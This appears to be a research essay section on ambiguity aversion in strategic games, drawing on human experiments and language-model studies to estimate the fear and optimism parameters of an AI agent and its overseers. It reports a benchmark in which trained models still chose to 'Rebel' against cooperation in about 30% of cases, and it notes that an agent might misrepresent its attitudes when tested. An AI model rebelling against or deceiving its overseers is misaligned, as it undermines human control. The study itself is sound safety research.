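Other theories can explain the same data. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players differ in how many steps they think ahead. The simplest players choose at random, the next kind reply to random play, and so on. Eichberger and Kelsey accept that quantal response explains the game with the 320 prize, and that both theories would probably fit better than Nash equilibrium because each has extra parameters. They prefer their own theory because researchers can measure attitudes to ambiguity outside the game and then test whether those values predict play. But they did not compare how well the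 three theories fit the data.

In the two example games, limited reasoning would be hard to distinguish from ambiguity. Suppose limited reasoning leads each side to think the other is equally likely to choose either action. In the mutual-fear game, restraint has an expected payoff of −2.5 and striking 1.5, so both sides strike. In the deterrence game, the agent complies (3 against 0) and the overseers are forceful (1.5 against −7.5). Players with Kilka and Weber's values of γ and λ would choose the same actions.

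The explanations make different predictions once the overseers think one step further. Overseers who expect compliance and have no doubts will relax, while those with a γ above 1/11 will stay forceful. An experimenter would therefore need to ask people what they expect as well as observe what they do.

### Urns and opponents

The case for measuring attitudes to ambiguity separately depends on people responding to ambiguity about an opponent as they do to ambiguity about an urn. An experiment with 181 students in New Delhi and Exeter tested this. The students played four games in which each player had one action with a guaranteed payoff. Between games, they bet on a version of Ellsberg's urn with balls labelled X, Y and Z, knowing the odds only for X.

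Participants were cautious in the games. In the two games with strategic complements, 63 and 73 percent of row players facing local opponents took the certain payoff, and only 13 and 17 percent chose the Nash equilibrium action. The column players' choices in those games are weaker evidence of caution, because their certain option was also their Nash action. In the two games with strategic substitutes, 54 and 65 percent of all row players took the certain payoff.

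The students were much less cautious with the urn. When every letter paid the same, 73 percent bet on X. When the prize for X fell from 100 to 95, 74 percent bet on Y or Z. Someone indifferent to small risks would switch to Y or Z only if they treated that letter as at least 31.7 percent likely, just below the 33.3 percent an even split implies. Students who were more cautious in the games were, if anything, slightly less cautious with the urn. This is a serious problem for predicting play in a standoff from choices about urns or shares.

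The opponent's familiarity had no consistent effect on caution. Some Exeter students played against both a local opponent and an Indian one. In three of the four games, fewer row players took the certain payoff against the Indian opponent, but column players were often more cautious against that opponent. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper used a starker contrast, having people play against a grandmother and a game theorist. Eichberger and Kelsey describe the results of that experiment as broadly supportive of the theory.

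However, Eichberger and Kelsey report that Ivanov found more ambiguity-loving subjects than ambiguity-averse ones in a 2011 experiment on ambiguity in games. So it is not settled whether people in games are usually more pessimistic or more optimistic, or by how much.

### People attacking computer networks

Experiments in which students play for small sums differ greatly from a conflict over control of computer systems. Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) studied a closer setting in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*. Participants spent two eight-hour sessions trying to break into a simulated company network of about 40 machines, and kept notes on what they did and why. A language model turned the notes and network records into a sequence of actions, and a second program estimated how likely each action was to show ambiguity aversion.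 The estimate rose when an attacker facing great uncertainty chose a familiar, safer action over a more uncertain one that might have achieved more.

Across 1,583 observations from 29 participants, the ambiguity aversion program's estimates averaged 0.212, compared with 0.439 from a similar program for loss aversion. Only the ambiguity program gave estimates above 0.5, which it did in 15 percent of cases. Signs of ambiguity aversion were most common when attackers were exploring the network.

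The figure of 0.212 is a program's confidence that a trait is present, not a γ, and Carney and colleagues had little data for setting the program's parameters. They also point out that attackers lost little by failing, since nobody ejected them from the network, which may have made them bolder than real attackers. An attacker may also choose a familiar tool because they are better at using it. The study shows how defenders might look for ambiguity aversion in an intruder, but not how much of it intruders have.

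### Language models and unknown odds

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mix. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models, which included versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, chose the known urn almost every time.

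A high rate of choosing the known urn does not imply a strong preference for it, though Tak and colleagues interpret this result as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people show. With neo-additive beliefs centred on an even split, a bet on the unknown urn is worth λ + (1 − γ − λ)/2, which is less than one half whenever γ is greater than λ. A model with no optimism would therefore choose the known urn every time, whether its γ was 0.02 or 0.9. A model that assumed the unknown urn had fewer red balls would also choose the known urn, because it could not bet on black.

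Wording and induced mood also affected the results. One version of Olmo3 appeared neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn slightly more often when the researchers told it to imagine feeling sad, but less often when they altered its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

In gambles with stated odds, Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. Tests that used only such gambles would therefore not have revealed its preference for the urn with known odds.

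In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve older models six questions about preferences, one of them based on Ellsberg's. Larger and newer models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, while its predecessor, Claude 2, did so for only one. Telling the models to think like a rational investor made their answers somewhat more consistent with expected utility.

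### Stated odds and training for caution

Research on current models has concentrated on risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a guaranteed payment and an even chance of a larger one. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, apparently because they calculated the expected value. Dozens of changes in wording had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, rewording could change the guaranteed payment it would accept instead by nearly one token.

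Several models were more cautious when more was at stake. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk when that value was 10 dollars, and about 15 percent when it was 10 million dollars. Some models took more risk when choosing for themselves than for people. In place of a gamble, Kimi K3 would accept a sure payment about 1.8 tokens smaller when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. A model that is careful with its users' money may therefore take more risks in pursuing its own goals.

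Training can change such attitudes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, introduced RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark relevant to Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse agents for cooperating. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars, then tested them on choices between a modest but likely reward, labelled "Cooperate", and an astronomically large but less likely one, labelled "Rebel".

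| Qwen3-8B | Share of astronomical-stakes cases in which it chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired choices) | about 70% |
| After direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| With activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) | 39% |

Caution learned from small prizes partly carried over to prizes many orders of magnitude larger. But even after the most successful training, the model rebelled in about 30% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe.

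RiskAverseOOD tests risk aversion rather than ambiguity aversion, because the benchmark gives the odds for each option. It also has no opponent, so the odds do not depend on anyone else's choices.

### Language models against opponents

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a game with payoffs in the same proportions as Goeree and Holt's game with the 320 prize. As row players, the models chose top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when they reasoned before answering, compared with 96 percent for people. These choices could reflect the same optimism as people's, but a model that expected its opponent to choose at random would also choose top, since the average payoff is 180 for top and 60 for bottom.

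Presentation mattered most when the payoffs did not favour either action. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as row player, and the other models almost always did the same. When Nemotron 3.5 answered without reasoning first, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. A model's average can therefore be close to the Nash equilibrium even if the model is just following the layout of the question.

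Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's. An estimate for one model could therefore be a poor guide to its successor.

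In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, much as Kreps and colleagues' theory of reputation would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. No γ or λ can explain this, because attacking dominates in the last round. Opus may have cared about something other than the stated payoffs, such as fairness, or may not have reasoned strategically. In either case, a researcher who took the payoffs at face value and solved for γ would get a meaningless number.

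In the stag hunt in *NetworkGames* (2025), each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A player who expects cooperation should cooperate unless its γ is above two thirds, so cooperation is possible with far more fear than in the mutual-fear game. The models cooperated only 53 percent of the time on average, but they were acting out assigned personalities, and those told to be guided by feeling cooperated significantly more than those told to be guided by thinking. The average may therefore reflect the mix of personalities more than the models themselves.

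A nuclear crisis is closer to a game of chicken, since backing down is usually better than all-out war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated crises. They sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave way or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. These results are a reason not to rely on the deterrence game, in which a visibly forceful posture makes the agent comply. However, the models were playing national leaders and may have been imitating the behavior they associated with such leaders.

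### Choosing values for γ and λ

If Kilka and Weber's values applied to both sides of a standoff, the mutual-fear game would end with both sides striking, and the deterrence game would end with compliance under forceful oversight. But the values come from individuals making financial decisions, and the experiments with students in Exeter and New Delhi showed that such decisions may reveal little about how people play against an opponent. The human evidence makes a γ above 10 percent plausible for an overseer, but it does not support any particular figure.

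Institutions may respond to ambiguity differently from the people in them. In a 2012 experiment, Keck and colleagues found that people were more likely to make ambiguity-neutral decisions in groups, or after talking to others, than alone, though Keller and colleagues found in 2007 that pairs were still ambiguity-averse. Neither study tested organisations that act on standing rules. A company that shuts an agent down after any unexplained behaviour acts as if its γ were high, even if all its employees are optimists.

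There is less evidence about AI agents. The urn choices suggest that γ exceeds λ in some small models, but don't show by how much, and none of these experiments measured a model's attitude to ambiguity and then had it play a game. Measuring both weights would not be difficult in principle. An experimenter could offer a model bets on an urn that holds balls of three colours in an unknown mix. For each colour, and then for each pair of colours, the experimenter would find the known chance of winning that the model considers as good as the bet. With neo-additive beliefs, the values of the three single-colour bets add up to 3λ + (1 − γ − λ), and those of the three pairs to 3λ + 2(1 − γ − λ). If each single colour is worth a 30 percent chance and each pair a 50 percent chance, the totals are 0.9 and 1.5. The difference, 0.6, is 1 − γ − λ, the model's confidence in its own estimate. Subtracting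 it from 0.9 gives 3λ = 0.3, so λ is 0.1 and γ is 0.3.

The calculation works even if the model treats some colours as more likely than others. An experimenter could therefore replace the colours with three things that overseers might do, and measure the model's doubt about people instead of urns. An agent that understood the purpose of the test could still misrepresent its attitude.
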